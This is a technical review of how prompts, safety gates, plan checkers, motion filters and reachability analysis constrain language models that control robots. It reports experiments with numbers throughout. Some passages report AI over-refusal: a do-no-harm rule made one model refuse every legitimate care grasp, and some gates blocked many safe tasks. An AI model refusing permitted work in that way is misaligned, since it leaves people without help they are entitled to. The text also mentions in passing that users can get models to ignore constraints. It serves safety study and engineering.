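Even Vemprala and colleagues' example of a good prompt, for a robot making an omelette, didn't prevent errors. The prompt listed a fridge, a bowl, a pan, oil and a stove, but ChatGPT's program also picked up eggs, which weren't on the list. The description of `go_to_location` was ambiguous because its argument was called `object_name` but the text mentioned coordinates. The program passed coordinates in some calls and names in others, and on a real robot one of the two would probably fail. The researchers thought a person needed to monitor the robot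 and intervene.

### What each part contributes

In *GSCE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) separately measured the effect of the parts that give the paper its name: guidelines, skill APIs (the functions the model may call), constraints and examples. They tested two 2024 models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, on 44 tasks for a drone in the AirSim simulator, such as "Fly 5 meters down, then fly 4 meters up." Each model wrote a program for every task three times, or 132 runs per prompt. A run counted as a success only if the drone reached every intermediate position in the right order.

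| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and skills only | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| With constraints | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| With examples | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| With examples that reason step by step | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| With constraints and examples that reason step by step (full prompt) | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Full prompt, but without step-by-step reasoning | 81.1% | 78.0% |
| Full prompt, but the examples don't apply the constraints | 53.8% | 61.4% |

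The success rates in the first row are low because programs have to follow AirSim's coordinate conventions. For example, the vertical coordinate increases downwards, so a program has to subtract 4 to make the drone climb 4 m. The constraints in this experiment were mostly facts of this kind, such as which way each axis points and how to convert between the drone's frame of reference and the world's. The jump from 7.6% to 51.5% therefore shows how much a model benefits from facts it needs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model would obey a constraint such as a speed limit.

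The examples helped much more when they applied the constraints. Examples that didn't apply them improved both models' results by only about two percentage points over a prompt with constraints and no examples. An engineer who adds a rule to a prompt should therefore also add an example in which the rule changes the answer.

Wang and colleagues' main comparison makes the combination of constraints and examples look slightly better than it is. The full prompt beat the examples-only prompt by about 24 points, but only the full prompt's examples included step-by-step reasoning. When both prompts included it, the gap was 19 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 11 for GPT-4o. (The check marks in one of the paper's tables indicate the reverse, but they contradict the text, which credits step-by-step reasoning with the improvement.)

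The success rate levelled off at just over 90% after four examples. Wang and colleagues recommend three or four, because each extra example makes every call more expensive. With the full prompt, the drone still flew the wrong path in 12 of GPT-4-Turbo's 132 runs and 14 of GPT-4o's.

### Do stronger models still need structured prompts?

Stronger models still benefit from structured prompts, at least in drone control. *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) reused 20 advanced flying tasks from this line of research. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 35% of them with a plain prompt, while GPT-5.5 completed all 20 with a structured prompt in each of five repetitions.

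Astu and Simmhan also designed five longer missions: delivering packages, surveying a farm, inspecting a power cable, inspecting radio towers, and finding and following a person in a hazard vest. Most required the program to use a camera and image-analysis software as well as fly. Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of the missions with a plain prompt, but it and GPT-5.5 both completed all five with the full prompt.

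To find out which information mattered, Astu and Simmhan removed parts of the prompt and ran each mission five times. The fixed part contained the same four components as Wang and colleagues' prompt. The rest described the current situation: the robot (its battery, speed limits and sensors), the available software and computers, and the surroundings (obstacles, flight corridors and local rules).

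| Information in the prompt | Missions completed (25 runs) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part only | 8% | 2–25% |
| Fixed part, robot and surroundings | 24% | 11–43% |
| Fixed part, robot and software | 60% | 41–77% |
| Fixed part, software and surroundings | 80% | 61–91% |
| Everything | 100% | 87–100% |

Each kind of information prevented different errors. The delivery programs couldn't reliably avoid obstacles without a description of the surroundings. Programs for the camera missions often failed if the prompt didn't list the available image-analysis software. The search for radio towers depended on information about how much ground the camera covered.

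This benefit will probably persist as models improve, because even a more capable model can't learn from its training where today's obstacles are or which camera the drone has. Astu and Simmhan point out that they varied the information but not its arrangement, so the experiment doesn't show that the structure itself matters. The same facts in an unsorted paragraph might work equally well.

The value of such information also depends on the task. *Towards No-Code Programming of Cobots* (2024), which tested programs for collaborative robot arms, found that information about the environment and context improved results only slightly, while removing the task information and examples worsened them.

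A better prompt doesn't make up for a weaker model. With the full prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 92% of the missions and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, completed 64%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 25 runs, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of 87%. The uncertainty is even greater because the runs were five missions repeated five times.

The longer prompt costs little. The provider can store the unchanging part and charge less for reusing it, which lowered the average cost of generating a program from $0.21 to $0.15.

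### When worked examples help

The evidence on worked examples is more mixed. When Astu and Simmhan removed all the examples, all of the longer missions failed. Two examples of flying between waypoints were enough for the delivery and the farm survey, which resemble them, but not for the other three missions. The programs had to use the team's own software library, which the models probably knew little about.

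Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, found a benefit for robot arms too. They tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks with 100 trials each. Average success fell when they removed the usage examples and left only the function definitions and descriptions. Without the examples, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of programs that experienced roboticists had written and debugged.

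Outside robotics, extra examples sometimes make strong models worse. *VoxelCodeBench* (2026) tested models that write programs to build 3D shapes. When it increased the number of examples from two or three to at least five, the share of correct shapes rose by 24.8 points for Gemini Pro but fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5 and 17.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that examples lowered GPT-4o's results on ordinary programming problems by about 5 to 6% when it had several attempts at each problem. In the drone experiment, however, examples helped GPT-4o a lot.

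One plausible explanation is that examples help when they show the model something it doesn't know, such as an unfamiliar library or the direction of an axis. If the model already knows how to do the task, the examples may only encourage it to copy irrelevant details. An engineer should test a robot's prompt with and without its examples, and repeat the test after switching models.

Some information works better as a tool than as text in the prompt. Fu and colleagues gave the model controlling one of their real robots ready-made functions for converting between coordinate systems, because models that wrote these conversions themselves sometimes made mistakes. Similarly, a drone tool called `fly_up` that takes a distance in metres would remove the need to explain which way the vertical axis points.

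### Adding a do-no-harm rule

A prompt can also contain a rule that restrains the model. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested prompts that asked a vision-language model for forces and included a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Their version told the model to give zero force and end its answer if it believed it might cause harm.

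The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini, all now several generations old. Some requests were to hurt a person, and others were for legitimate physical care, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist.

In the larger test, with 1,800 queries, the models had to provide a wrench, a set of six numbers for the forces and torques along three axes. Xie and colleagues counted any wrench with a magnitude above 5, with no unit, as harmful or helpful, depending on the request. In a smaller test of 360 queries, the models had to provide a grip force, and any force above zero counted.

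| Model | Harmful wrenches, without → with rule | Helpful wrenches, without → with rule | Helpful grasps, without → with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% → 0% | 31% → 18% | 73% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% → 32% | 44% → 25% | 99% → 35% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84% → 27% | 75% → 72% | 100% → 100% |
| Average | 53% → 19% | 50% → 38% | 91% → 45% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 39% instead of 38% for helpful wrenches.) Harmful grasps fell from 67% to 1.7%, or one answer in 60.

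The rule clearly reduced harmful answers, but its effect on helpful ones differed greatly between models. With the rule, GPT-4.1 Mini still gave every helpful grasp, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none. Claude had already refused all the harmful grasps without the rule, so adding it to the grasping prompt made Claude less helpful with no measurable benefit.

The rule also didn't work as a force limit. On the helpful tasks, the magnitude of Claude's wrenches roughly doubled, from 9.4 to 18.5, perhaps because the model refused some requests that it had previously answered with a small force. Gemini sometimes identified a request as harmful and provided a large force anyway. The rule was generally less effective in more complex prompts.

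No robot moved in either test, so the results show only what the models wrote. A "helpful" wrench might have pushed in the wrong direction or far too hard, while a harmful one with a magnitude of 4.9 didn't count. The threshold has no unit, so it can't be compared with limits such as 140 N for a clamped hand. As in the ROSClaw experiment, the harmful requests came from the user, so the results don't measure hallucination.

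### Why a limit in a prompt guarantees nothing

A prompt changes only how likely the model is to write a given value. The instruction "Never exceed 0.12 m/s" makes a speed of 1.5 m/s less likely, but the model can still write it. A validator with the same limit rejects that speed whenever the model writes it.

Even a small error rate matters because a robot carries out many commands. Suppose a model exceeds the speed limit in 1% of its calls, and a better prompt reduces this to 0.1%. In a job with 250 independent calls, the chance of at least one excessive speed falls from 92% to 22%. Over four such jobs, it reaches 63% even with the better prompt. The prompt removes 90% of the errors, but the robot still needs a speed cap for the rest.

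Testing can't turn a prompt into a guarantee either, because the result would apply only to that model, that prompt and similar tasks.

Wang and colleagues warn that a model may generate code that omits a written constraint, or that a user may get it to ignore one. A model can also follow the prompt and still cause an accident if the prompt is wrong, for example because someone has put up a ladder since the last update. Although their system got a perfect score, Astu and Simmhan state that it "is not a formal safety controller". For real flights, they recommend keeping pre-flight checks, geofences (software boundaries that a drone may not cross), emergency stops and in-flight monitoring.

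The numerical limits still belong in the prompt. The safest approach is to store each limit once and have software copy it into both the prompt and the validator. Otherwise, someone may lower the speed limit in the validator from 0.25 to 0.12 m/s and forget to change the prompt, and the model will keep requesting speeds that the validator rejects.

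## Which errors do checks before execution catch?

A pre-execution check can examine the user's instruction, the whole plan, generated code, a single tool call, or the motion a planner computes from that call. Each of these contains different information, so a check on one can miss an error that is obvious in another.

| What the check examines | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
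| Instruction | A request to hand boiling tea to a toddler | A bad plan for a harmless request |
| Whole plan | Switching on a stove with a towel on it | A gripper path that hits the table |
| Generated code | A call to a function that doesn't exist | A dangerous value computed while the program runs |
| Single call | Picking up a cup that isn't there | A call that becomes dangerous because of a later one |
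| Planned motion | An arm path through the table | A collision-free path with boiling tea in the gripper |

### Five valid calls, one unsafe plan

Suppose a user asks a household robot to pick the towel up off the floor and heat the stove. The model can use the robot tools that Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, defined for their experiments. Each tool has preconditions, and a simulator rejects any call that names an unknown tool or object or whose preconditions don't hold. The model writes this plan:

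| Step | Call | Why the simulator accepts it | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `walk(towel)` | Walking has no preconditions | The robot is next to the towel |
| 2 | `grab(towel)` | The towel is near and the hands are empty | The robot holds the towel |
| 3 | `walk(stove)` | Walking has no preconditions | The robot is at the stove |
| 4 | `puton(towel, stove)` | The robot holds the towel near the stove | The towel lies on the cold stove |
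| 5 | `switchon(stove)` | The stove is near and has a switch | The stove heats up under the towel |

Every object exists, every call is physically possible and no speed or force is too high, but the plan could start a fire. An instruction check would also have passed the instruction, because it was harmless. A check can detect the danger only if it considers the effect of step 4 together with step 5.

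A check on single calls could still catch this error if it compared `switchon(stove)` with what is on the stove, but only after the robot had carried out four steps. A plan-level check would reject the sequence before the robot moved. The delay is harmless here because the towel is on a cold stove, but with another plan, the check might stop the robot while it is holding a pan of hot oil.

### Checking the instruction

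*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate, which accepts an instruction, rejects it, or defers it until someone supplies missing information.

SafeGate first uses a language model (GPT-4o in the benchmark) to look for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (the task exceeds the robot's abilities) and consequential (the result is dangerous even if the action isn't, such as a box left on the stairs). The model considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the user, which makes 12 combinations. It records each hazard's severity and whether it can be prevented, and lists missing facts, such as the user's age.

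SafeGate then links each hazard to a template in which people have written down the conditions that prevent it. Finally, ordinary code applies fixed rules in this order:

1. Reject the instruction if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
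5. Otherwise accept.

Obi and colleagues tested these stages on a benchmark of 230 written robot tasks. They compared SafeGate with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each task from a single prompt, and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which can't defer. SELP translates the user's command into a logical formula and blocks steps that would violate it. RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), compares plans with safety rules.

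| System | Safe tasks accepted (of 83) | Unsafe tasks accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous tasks deferred (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single prompt | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | – |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | – |

(The counts come from the published percentages, which fit 229 tasks rather than 230.)

SafeGate's main advantage over a plain GPT-4o prompt was that it blocked only 6 safe tasks instead of 40. Both blocked all 100 unsafe tasks, though the true rate of accepting unsafe tasks could still be as high as about 3%. SafeGate did worse on the ambiguous tasks, where the benchmark counted asking for more information as correct. It asked on only 13 of 46, while GPT-4o asked on about 42.

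The comparison with SELP and RoboGuard is less informative, because neither was designed to screen instructions. SELP assumes the instruction is safe, and RoboGuard normally checks a plan against a map the robot has built.

In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulated household, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe scenarios, so a gate that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. The tests on a physical robot produced only qualitative results.

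The fixed rules always give the same decision for the same hazard report, but GPT-4o writes that report. If GPT-4o overlooks the toddler, the boiling tea will pass the check.

A robot can also defer when the model can't tell which of several actions the user wants. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a planner in which the language model scores several candidate actions. The designers use example instructions with known answers to choose a score threshold that the correct action exceeds in, say, 90% of cases. If only one action scores above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. İşcan (2026) points out in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* that this guarantee covers all tasks together, including those where a person helped, and doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking.

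### Checking the whole plan

Once SafeGate accepts an instruction, it combines the matching templates into a contract for the plan. A contract consists of guards, which must hold before a particular action; invariants, which must hold after every step; and abort conditions, which halt the robot if they become true.

A guard for the stove could require that nothing flammable is on it before `switchon(stove)` runs. This catches the plan above, but not a plan that switches the stove on first and then puts the towel on it. An invariant that the stove must never be on with a towel on top catches both. SafeGate goes through the plan step by step, updating a symbolic description of the scene and testing the contract at each point. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a fixed number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the task. During execution, it repeats the checks and halts at the first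 violation, and the planner can't override the halt.

Temporal logic is a more general way to write rules about order. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One possible rule for the stove is that after the robot puts the towel on the stove, it must not switch the stove on until it has picked the towel up. Software can convert such a rule into an automaton, which moves between states as it reads the plan. It starts in the state "clear". The call `puton(towel, stove)` moves it to "covered", and `grab(towel)` moves it back. If the automaton reads `switchon(stove)` while in "covered", it enters a "violation" state that it can't leave, and the software rejects the plan.

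In RoboGuard, an engineer writes general rules in plain English. Ravichandran and colleagues used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A separate GPT-4o model turns these into temporal-logic rules for the regions and objects on a map that the robot maintains. Code then converts the temporal-logic rules into an automaton and checks the plan against it. When the map changes, RoboGuard rewrites the temporal-logic rules. In one test, the map initially contained no people, so the robot could explore freely. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a rule that kept it from driving into them.

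Most of the RoboGuard experiments involved deliberate attacks, so they provide little evidence about ordinary errors. When asked for harmful behaviour without an attack, the planner complied in 1.3% of 210 simulated cases without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it, a difference of two or three cases. RoboGuard let all ten safe tasks through, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a refusal rate of 25%, which is about the rate in SafeGate's benchmark, where RoboGuard refused 21 of 83 safe tasks.

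Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the temporal-logic rules, whatever plan the first model proposes. GPT-4o writes those rules, and the proof doesn't cover whether they are the right ones. Taheri and colleagues gave RoboGuard a request that would leave an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's model wrote a rule that forbade the robot to switch the oven off, and the code enforced it correctly. In their tests, they traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a faulty rule.

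Their own system, RuleGraph, uses more stages. A language model writes rules for the scene, splits the instruction into parts and discards any harmful parts. It then makes a separate plan for each remaining rule, so eight rules produce eight plans that reach the same goal, each without breaking its own rule. RuleGraph combines these plans in pairs, and after three rounds one plan has to satisfy all eight rules. At each stage, code tests the preconditions and a language model judges whether the plan obeys the rules. The judge doesn't see the planner's explanation, so it can't be swayed by a persuasive one.

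Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 instructions, most of which mixed legitimate requests with a harmful one. A plan counted as correct if it completed all the legitimate requests and none of the harmful ones. The comparison included SafePlan, an earlier system that screens the instruction and then verifies the plan.

| Method | Plans with the harmful outcome (of 97) | Instructions handled correctly (of 97) |
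|---|---|---|
| No check | 97 | 0 |
| One plan, revised by a model judge | 14 | 18 |
| RoboGuard | 9 | 16 |
| SafePlan | 5 | 19 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 81 |

RoboGuard and SafePlan accept or refuse an instruction as a whole, which explains much of the gap in the last column. RuleGraph refused none of the 40 entirely safe instructions. When the researchers replaced the graph with a single planning stage for all the rules, the system handled 65 instructions correctly and allowed two harmful outcomes. Planning for one rule at a time seems to help, but it needs many more model calls. The harmful parts of the instructions were deliberate, so the results don't measure how many accidental errors, like the towel on the stove, RuleGraph would catch.

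### Checking generated code

If the model writes a program instead of tool calls, a static checker can parse the program without running it and compare each function name and constant with a list of what is allowed. This catches invented functions, attempts to read files or open network connections, and out-of-range constants.

It is harder to check values that the program computes. This loop uses the tool from the earlier schema, which allows heights from 0.05 to 0.60 m:

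```python
for i in range(6):
    move_above("blue_cup", 0.50 - 0.10 * i)
```

The constants 0.50 and 0.10 would both be valid heights, but the loop's last pass sends the gripper to a height of 0, through the cup and onto the table. A more thorough checker can work out that `i` runs from 0 to 5, so the height falls from 0.50 to 0. It can't do this if the height comes from a camera reading, because the reading doesn't exist until the program runs.

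An engineer can also run the program with a simulated robot that records every call. The record shows the values the program computes, but only for the simulated sensor readings. A branch that handles a slipping gripper may never run in the test, so the functions that move the robot still need their own checks.

Some systems use a language model to check the code. Obi and colleagues mention one such system for drone programs that depends on fine-tuning, and warn that it may still produce unsafe results on inputs unlike its training data.

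### Checking a single call against the current state

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, developed a system that compares each action with the current state of a laboratory. Their example is a rule for hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." (Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the two together release chlorine gas.)

A fine-tuned language model converts the sentence into a form with fixed fields. The type is chemical incompatibility, the substances are the two chemicals, and the actions are pouring, transferring and mixing. The condition is that the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance. The severity is high, and the response is to block the action. Software turns this form into a guard that checks what is in both containers before each pour.

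The researchers replayed 100 simulated scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, with guards from different sources.

| Source of the guards | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios wrongly flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No guards | 7 | 1 |
| Keyword patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 |
| Rules labelled by people | 54 | 4 |

Hazards went undetected for two reasons. The fine-tuned model caught 13 fewer than the hand-labelled rules because of translation errors. Even the hand-labelled rules missed the other 16, which included runaway heat from a chemical reaction, because LabGuard had no type of guard for them. The hand-labelled rules also flagged four safe scenarios, so a perfect translator wouldn't eliminate false alarms.

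LabGuard reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% baseline already includes guards, written by the same language model before fine-tuning.

LabGuard also includes a filter that limits workspace, joint positions and speed without using the laboratory rules. In a pouring test, the complete system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and this filter alone reduced them to 0.9, so much of the benefit may come from ordinary motion limits. All the tests were in simulation.

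If the software can't turn a rule into a guard, it rejects the rule, which leaves the robot without protection against the hazard the rule was meant to address. Each rejected rule is therefore a reason not to start the procedure.

### Checking the planned motion

Even a sensible tool call can produce a dangerous path, as it did when the field robot reached for the screwdriver. Before a motion starts, software can check whether the arm can reach the target and whether any part of it would hit something on the way.

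To test for collisions, the software represents the arm and its surroundings as simple shapes and looks for overlaps at many points along the path. The points have to be close together, because if the gripper moves 5 cm between two of them, the test can miss a plate standing on edge. The shapes also have to include whatever the gripper is holding.

A full simulation can catch problems that a geometric check can't, such as a stack of plates toppling when the arm pulls one out. But Samani and Atkeson warn that passing a simulation guarantees nothing about the physical outcome until someone has measured how far the simulator's results differ from real ones.

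#### Reachable sets

A collision test usually examines one path, although a real robot never follows it exactly. Reachability analysis computes every position the robot could be in, given limits on its errors. Suppose a mobile base is commanded to drive at 0.2 m/s for 3 seconds, and its starting position is uncertain by 2 cm and its speed by 10%. It should travel 0.60 m, but it could end up anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68 m ahead. An obstacle at 0.65 m is 5 cm beyond the end of the intended path but within the reachable set, so the check rejects the command.

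*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies reachability analysis to robots that language models steer directly. Its method estimates the reachable sets from recordings of the robot's past movements, so it doesn't need an exact model of the robot's mechanics. If a set overlaps an obstacle, the software tries to adjust the plan. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan or brakes to a stop.

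The guarantee holds only if the obstacles don't move, the robot senses all of them instantly, and the recordings cover its behaviour well enough. The sets also grow with the length of the plan. After 10 seconds, the base in the example could be anywhere from 1.78 to 2.22 m ahead, so the check would refuse many long motions that are safe. Checking a few seconds at a time reduces this problem.

#### Control barrier functions

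A control barrier function adjusts a motion instead of rejecting it. An engineer defines a function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a gripper above a table, *h* can be the gripper's height above the surface minus 2 cm. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a similar margin, setting the boundary a fixed distance short of the real wall and ceiling.

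At every control step, the software requires that

*ḣ* ≥ −*γh*

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and *γ* is a positive constant. The closer the gripper is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. With *γ* = 2 per second, it may descend at 0.12 m/s when it is 6 cm above the boundary, at 0.06 m/s when it is 3 cm above, and not at all at the boundary.

If the requested velocity *u*_nom meets this condition, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise, the filter finds the permitted velocity *u* that minimises

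½‖*u* − *u*_nom‖²

which is the permitted velocity closest to the request. Suppose the gripper is 3 cm above the boundary, and the request is to move sideways at 0.08 m/s and down at 0.12 m/s. The filter keeps the sideways speed and halves the downward speed to 0.06 m/s.

*γ* determines when the filter intervenes. For a descent at 0.12 m/s, the filter starts to slow the gripper 6 cm above the boundary with *γ* = 2 and 12 cm above it with *γ* = 1. A larger *γ* allows faster work but requires harder braking. At *γ* = 50, the gripper would have to brake at 6 m/s², more than the example arm can manage. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) notes that filtering velocities still works on a real arm if its controller follows the commands closely, but the safe region has to shrink to allow for the remaining tracking error.

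The method can work well on hardware. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026), a person steered a Franka arm by remote control and tried to drive it into fixed obstacles, but the filter kept every monitored point on the arm clear of them. In a separate test, the arm moved back and forth between two points more than 25 times in under four minutes, so the filter didn't slow it severely.

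Some hazards are much harder to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a learned filter that uses camera images to keep a robot from spilling a bag's contents. One such filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

As with a clamp on speed, the tool has to report any change to the model.

### SAFER: a second model for the plan and a filter for the motion

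*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system that checks both plans and motions. One language model plans a task for several robots, such as an arm, a drone and a robot dog. A second checks the plan for hazards and suggests changes. Each robot has its own language model that predicts whether the robot can carry out its next step. Software then converts each step into a motion goal and the safety constraints into control barrier functions, which filter the motion.

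In one of the paper's examples of a bad plan, a drone lands on a checkout counter while an arm is still working there. The second model might detect the conflict and make the drone wait. If it doesn't, a barrier function that keeps the robots apart should still stop the drone from hitting the arm, although the task may stall. In another example, the arm grabs an object but the plan omits the step of putting it down. No motion in that plan is unsafe, so only a check on the plan can catch the mistake.

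Khan and colleagues tested the planning part of SAFER on 40 simulated tasks and used another language model to count violations of 15 safety criteria. Plans averaged about 15 steps and 18 violations with GPT-4o, compared with about 19 steps and 8 violations with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

The paper reports improvements over GPT-4o without SAFER for both models. For DeepSeek-R1, this comparison changes both the model and the safety system, so it doesn't show how much SAFER contributed. A language model counted the violations, so the figures don't show how many would have caused harm. Neither the number of steps nor the number of violations shows how often the second model objected to a safe plan. Khan and colleagues also ran hardware experiments with two arms and a person.

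### Code or a second language model?

All these systems combine language models with ordinary code, but they divide the work differently.

| System | What a language model supplies | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | The hazards, their severity and the missing facts | Decides on the instruction and checks the plan against the contract |
| RoboGuard | Temporal-logic rules for the current map | Runs the plan through the automaton |
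| RuleGraph | Rules, plans and verdicts on whether a plan obeys the rules | Tests each action's preconditions |
| LabGuard | A translation of written laboratory rules | Compares each action with the state of the laboratory |
| SAFER | The plan, the safety review and the constraints | Filters the motion |

Code is predictable, and people can test it thoroughly, but it checks only what someone has written into it. A language model can recognise a danger that nobody listed, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon, but it can also overlook a danger or invent one. In the Blocksworld experiment, GPT-4 missed most of the invalid plans it judged and wrongly rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. GPT-4o did much better as the judge in Taheri and colleagues' test, where it stopped all but 14 of the 97 harmful plans.

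A second model that reviews the plan may also miss the planner's errors. Samani and Atkeson warn that models with shared training data can make similar mistakes. They cite a chemistry study in which every language model tested underestimated the same quantity, so averaging their answers couldn't have removed the error. If the planner wrongly classifies a plastic bowl as oven-safe, the reviewing model may well make the same error.

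İşcan measured how well code can catch information that a language model invents. A small model read a written requirement and had to state which quantity a sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. Some requirements didn't contain the answer. The model handled 22 of these and made up an answer for 21. The checking code accepted an answer only if it could derive both facts from the text or from a user's reply, and it rejected all 21.

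The code released 83 answers in the main test, all of them correct, and withheld 13 that the requirement and the user's reply should have supported. In a later test, 1 of 146 releases was wrong. The code released wrong answers more often when the user made a mistake, in 169 of the 431 combinations of tasks and wrong replies that İşcan tried. It could test whether an answer followed from the available text, but not whether the text was true. The experiment involved no hardware.

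When a system uses both code and a language model to check motions, the model should only be able to add refusals. If it can overrule the code, it could hallucinate a justification and allow a motion that the code had correctly rejected.

### Errors in the scene

All these checks depend on a description of the scene, and an error in that description affects both the plan and the check, as happened in the failed attempt to put fruit in a bowl. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map as a requirement for RoboGuard. Samani and Atkeson similarly note that a motion filter can block only the violations its model predicts.

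A safety margin covers small errors. If camera measurements can be off by 3 cm and the arm can stray from its path by 1 cm, a 2 cm margin is too small, but a 5 cm margin is enough. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) widens the margin when a vision-language model is less confident about the scene. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Wide margins also block safe motions. With 5 cm on each side, an 8 cm wide gripper can't enter a gap narrower than 18 cm.

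A margin doesn't help much when the description of the scene is out of date. While a slow model chooses its next call, someone can put a hand where the last picture shows empty space. In the Franka test with fixed obstacles, the software built its map only once, at the start, so it would have missed anything that moved afterwards. The robot should take a new picture after the model answers and run the collision test on it.

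Cameras also miss things entirely, such as a transparent glass or a child behind a counter. One precaution is to treat any space the sensors haven't observed as occupied. The robot then can't move into a hidden area until it has looked there, but it may still hit a transparent glass because the space appears empty in the camera images.

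## What do low limits miss, and what do they cost?

A speed cap reduces an arm's kinetic energy but not the heat in what it carries, so an arm moving at 0.1 m/s can still scald a child by spilling hot tea. At that speed, a 12 kg arm has a kinetic energy of 0.06 joules. The 0.3 kg of tea it is carrying gives off about 63,000 joules as it cools from 85 to 35 °C, roughly a million times as much.

### Harm without speed or force

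A force cap offers little protection against a blade. If a knife edge 0.01 mm wide touches skin along 10 mm of its length, the contact area is 0.001 cm², and a push of 1 N produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm². That pressure is nearly four times the limit for the palm, and the gripper needs about 1 N to hold the knife at all. Mixing incompatible chemicals, such as bleach and acid, is dangerous however gently the robot pours them.

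A robot can also cause harm by moving something that a person needs. If it carries a walking frame to the far side of the room, it touches nobody, but the owner may fall an hour later when they stand up and reach for the frame. Sinha and colleagues describe such delays as typical of hazards that depend on context. Their examples include leaving plastic on a stove and giving uncut blueberries to an infant. An earlier action can also make a later one dangerous, as when a robot loosens a container's lid and then picks up the container by the lid.

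Low speed still helps a little with these hazards because it gives a person or a monitor more time to step in. An arm carrying tea 0.6 m takes 6 seconds at 0.1 m/s and less than a second at 1.5 m/s. The extra time helps only if the person or monitor notices the problem before the arm finishes moving.

### Do models recognise these hazards?

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) wrote 31 harmful tasks for a robot, mixed them with ordinary chores, and asked four chatbots to rate how difficult and how acceptable each task was. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, accepted 10 of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) accepted 8, Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1.

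Taking mobility aids away from their users without permission was the only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted. The wording of a task also mattered. All four rejected "sexual predation" by name, but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

These counts are now mostly of historical interest. They come from December 2023 chatbots that answered each version of the prompt only once, and no robot was involved. Azeem and colleagues consider a system unsafe to deploy if it fails even once. In The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025), Azeem argues that a system directing robots near vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device.

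Newer tests make the model plan or act, which is closer to what a robot needs. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on planning tasks from a benchmark called DESPITE. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can achieve this by putting the knife on the table or in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach. The model isn't told which actions are dangerous. Ordinary code then checks whether the plan works and whether it triggers a danger.

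Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but just over 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting made safe plans in 81.4% of the cases where its plans worked, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

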